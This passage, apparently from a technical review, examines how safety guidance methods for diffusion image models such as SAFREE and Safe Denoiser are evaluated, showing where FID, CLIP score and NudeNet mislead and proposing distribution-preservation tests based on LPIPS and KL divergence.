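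On diffusion transformers, the same method can improve safety on one model and reduce it on another. SAFREE made Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large safer but FLUX.1 Dev less safe. The direction of the effect can also depend on the measure. In tests by Xue and colleagues on Stable Diffusion 3.5, SAeUron reduced the share of flagged images from 45.7% to 39.6%, but raised the share of prompts with at least one flagged image in ten from 77.8% to 84.1%. It would therefore look harmful to an operator concerned about users who try a prompt ten times.

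NudeNet may also behave differently on these models. *TEA* (2026), which retrains the text encoder, examined FLUX.1 Dev images that NudeNet had counted as successful attacks and found false positives among them. It suggests that sharper, more realistic skin makes a body-part detector more likely to respond, even when the subject is clothed.

### What FID mixes together

Every combined method in the benchmark has a better FID than the unprotected model and a worse CLIP score. Kim and colleagues attribute this, in the case of Safe Denoiser, to a weaker dependence on the prompt. Strong prompt guidance makes images less varied, which worsens FID, and their correction restores some of the variety. They also caution that small FID gains may not be visible in the images. Lowering the ordinary guidance scale of the unprotected model would be a useful control, since it might improve FID in the same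 way without any safeguard.

In the Safety-Guided Flow paper, Kim and colleagues tested variety directly. They prompted Stable Diffusion 3 with "a photo of" followed by one of 500 ImageNet classes, and used training photographs as the negation set. They wrote their own version of Shielded Diffusion because its code was not public. The last three columns refer to runs that were "stopped early", meaning that guidance acted only from $t = 1$ to $t = 0.78$. The Vendi score estimates how many effectively different images a set contains.

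| Guidance | Strength $\lambda$ | FID, whole run | FID, stopped early | Vendi score | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29.8 | 29.8 | 2.88 | 0.139 | 0.883 |
| Shielded Diffusion | 1 | 51.8 | 48.5 | 5.87 | 0.353 | 0.521 |
| Safety-Guided Flow | 1 | 36.8 | 31.8 | 3.08 | 0.135 | 0.836 |
| Shielded Diffusion | 0.03 | 38.2 | 32.8 | 3.11 | 0.138 | 0.826 |
| Safety-Guided Flow | 0.03 | 37.3 | 32.0 | 3.08 | 0.140 | 0.833 |

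At strength 1, Safety-Guided Flow has a better FID than Shielded Diffusion (31.8 against 48.5), but it changed the variety of the images very little, while Shielded Diffusion doubled the variety and made the images much less realistic. $\lambda$ multiplies a different formula in each method, so the same strength does not necessarily guide both equally. At strength 0.03, the FID scores differ by less than one point.

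Safety-Guided Flow's results also hardly change when $\lambda$ falls by a factor of 33, and Shielded Diffusion's weak setting gives almost the same numbers. If the push caused the loss relative to the unguided model, a much weaker push should have brought FID closer to 29.8. The code for applying the push may alter the sampler even when the push is negligible, which a run through the same code with $\lambda = 0$ would test. Without that test, the table is weak evidence that a long push harms quality.

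The memorization test shows a different problem with FID. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, until it reproduced its training pictures, then used those pictures as the negation set. The similarity column gives the 95th percentile of similarity between generated and training images, so it describes the closest copies.

| Guidance | Similarity | FID | CLIP score |
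|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.437 | 41.2 | 31.8 |
| Whole run | 0.317 | 43.1 | 31.4 |
| Stopped early | 0.328 | 32.4 | 30.9 |

Guidance throughout the run made the model's FID slightly worse, while stopping guidance early made it much better. But guidance throughout the run did slightly better at preventing copying, which was the purpose of the test. FID cannot detect copying on its own, since a sampler that returned exactly the reference photographs would score zero, the best possible FID.

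### Measurements that would detect conditioning

The benchmark does not test whether a safeguard preserves the model's own distribution of safe images. The simplest check uses harmless prompts. If only one image in a thousand is unsafe for some caption, the exact correction is almost zero in nearly every run, so the guided and unguided samplers should produce nearly identical images when given the same starting noise and the same jitter. LPIPS, which *Beyond the Safety Tax* reports alongside FID and CLIP score, can measure the difference between each pair. The check works only for harmless prompts, because exact conditioning may change individual safe images when a large share of a prompt's images is unsafe.

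Kil and colleagues come close to this check by computing FID against Stable Diffusion 1.4's own images instead of photographs. SAFREE scores 9.0, and Safe Latent Diffusion scores between 11.1 and 18.5, depending on its setting. In the common benchmark, SAFREE's FID against photographs differs from the unprotected model's by only 0.3. That difference doesn't measure how much SAFREE changes the images, because two different sets of images can be equally far from a third. Two retraining methods, ESD and SDD, score 4.9 and 4.7, so they change the model's output less than any of the training-free safeguards. Comparing two unguided sets made from different seeds would show how much of each score is sampling noise.

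For prompts that often produce unsafe images, guidance should preserve the relative frequencies of the safe ones. To test this, an experimenter would run the unprotected model many times, discard the unsafe images, sort the rest into kinds, such as robed figures and swimmers, and compare their proportions with those in the guided images. Detecting a shift from 75% to 65% robed figures takes about 330 safe images each from the guided and unguided models, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. That requires about 825 unguided runs if 40% of a prompt's images are safe and about 8,700 if only 3.8% are, so prompts of moderate risk are more practical.

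Kim and colleagues made a small version of this comparison when they tried to remove women from a model of human faces. They computed FID against photographs of men, which approximates the distance to the desired distribution. Shielded Diffusion lowered the share of women to 53.1% and Safe Denoiser to 55.6%, so Shielded Diffusion would rank first if only unwanted images were counted. But Safe Denoiser lowered FID from 109.1 to 96.6, while Shielded Diffusion raised it to 130.5.

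The size of the push gives another test, which does not require sorting images into kinds. Suppose a safeguard lowers a prompt's unsafe share from $u$ to $a$. By the chain rule for KL divergence, the guided runs must diverge from the unguided ones by at least

$$a\log\frac{a}{u} + (1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-u}$$

A method reaches the minimum KL divergence from the original model only if it keeps the original proportions among runs that end safely and among runs that do not. Reducing the share of unsafe runs from 50% to 10% requires at least 0.37 nats. For removing them completely, the minimum is $-\log P(\text{safe})$, the divergence produced by exact conditioning.

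The actual divergence is easy to compute for the benchmark's sampler, which adds noise at each step. Each step contributes the squared distance between the guided and unguided means, divided by twice the variance of that step's noise. The divergence is the sum of these contributions, averaged over guided runs. The sum has to stop before the last step, which usually adds no noise.

Metzer, Elad and colleagues (2026), in *Perception–Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling*, measure prompt guidance on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.2 in much the same way. They convert a divergence $V$ into a coverage index $e^{-V}$. If a distribution keeps only a subset of the original, in its original proportions, the index equals that subset's original probability. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the index fell as prompts became more specific, and it was roughly a constant multiple of the share of COCO photographs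 that matched them. A safety test could avoid that constant factor by counting safe images from the same model.

A divergence close to the minimum would show that a safeguard nearly conditions the model on safety. A larger one would be ambiguous, because a method can alter the intermediate steps more than necessary and still produce safe images in the right proportions. Resolving the ambiguity would require measuring the frequencies of the finished images.
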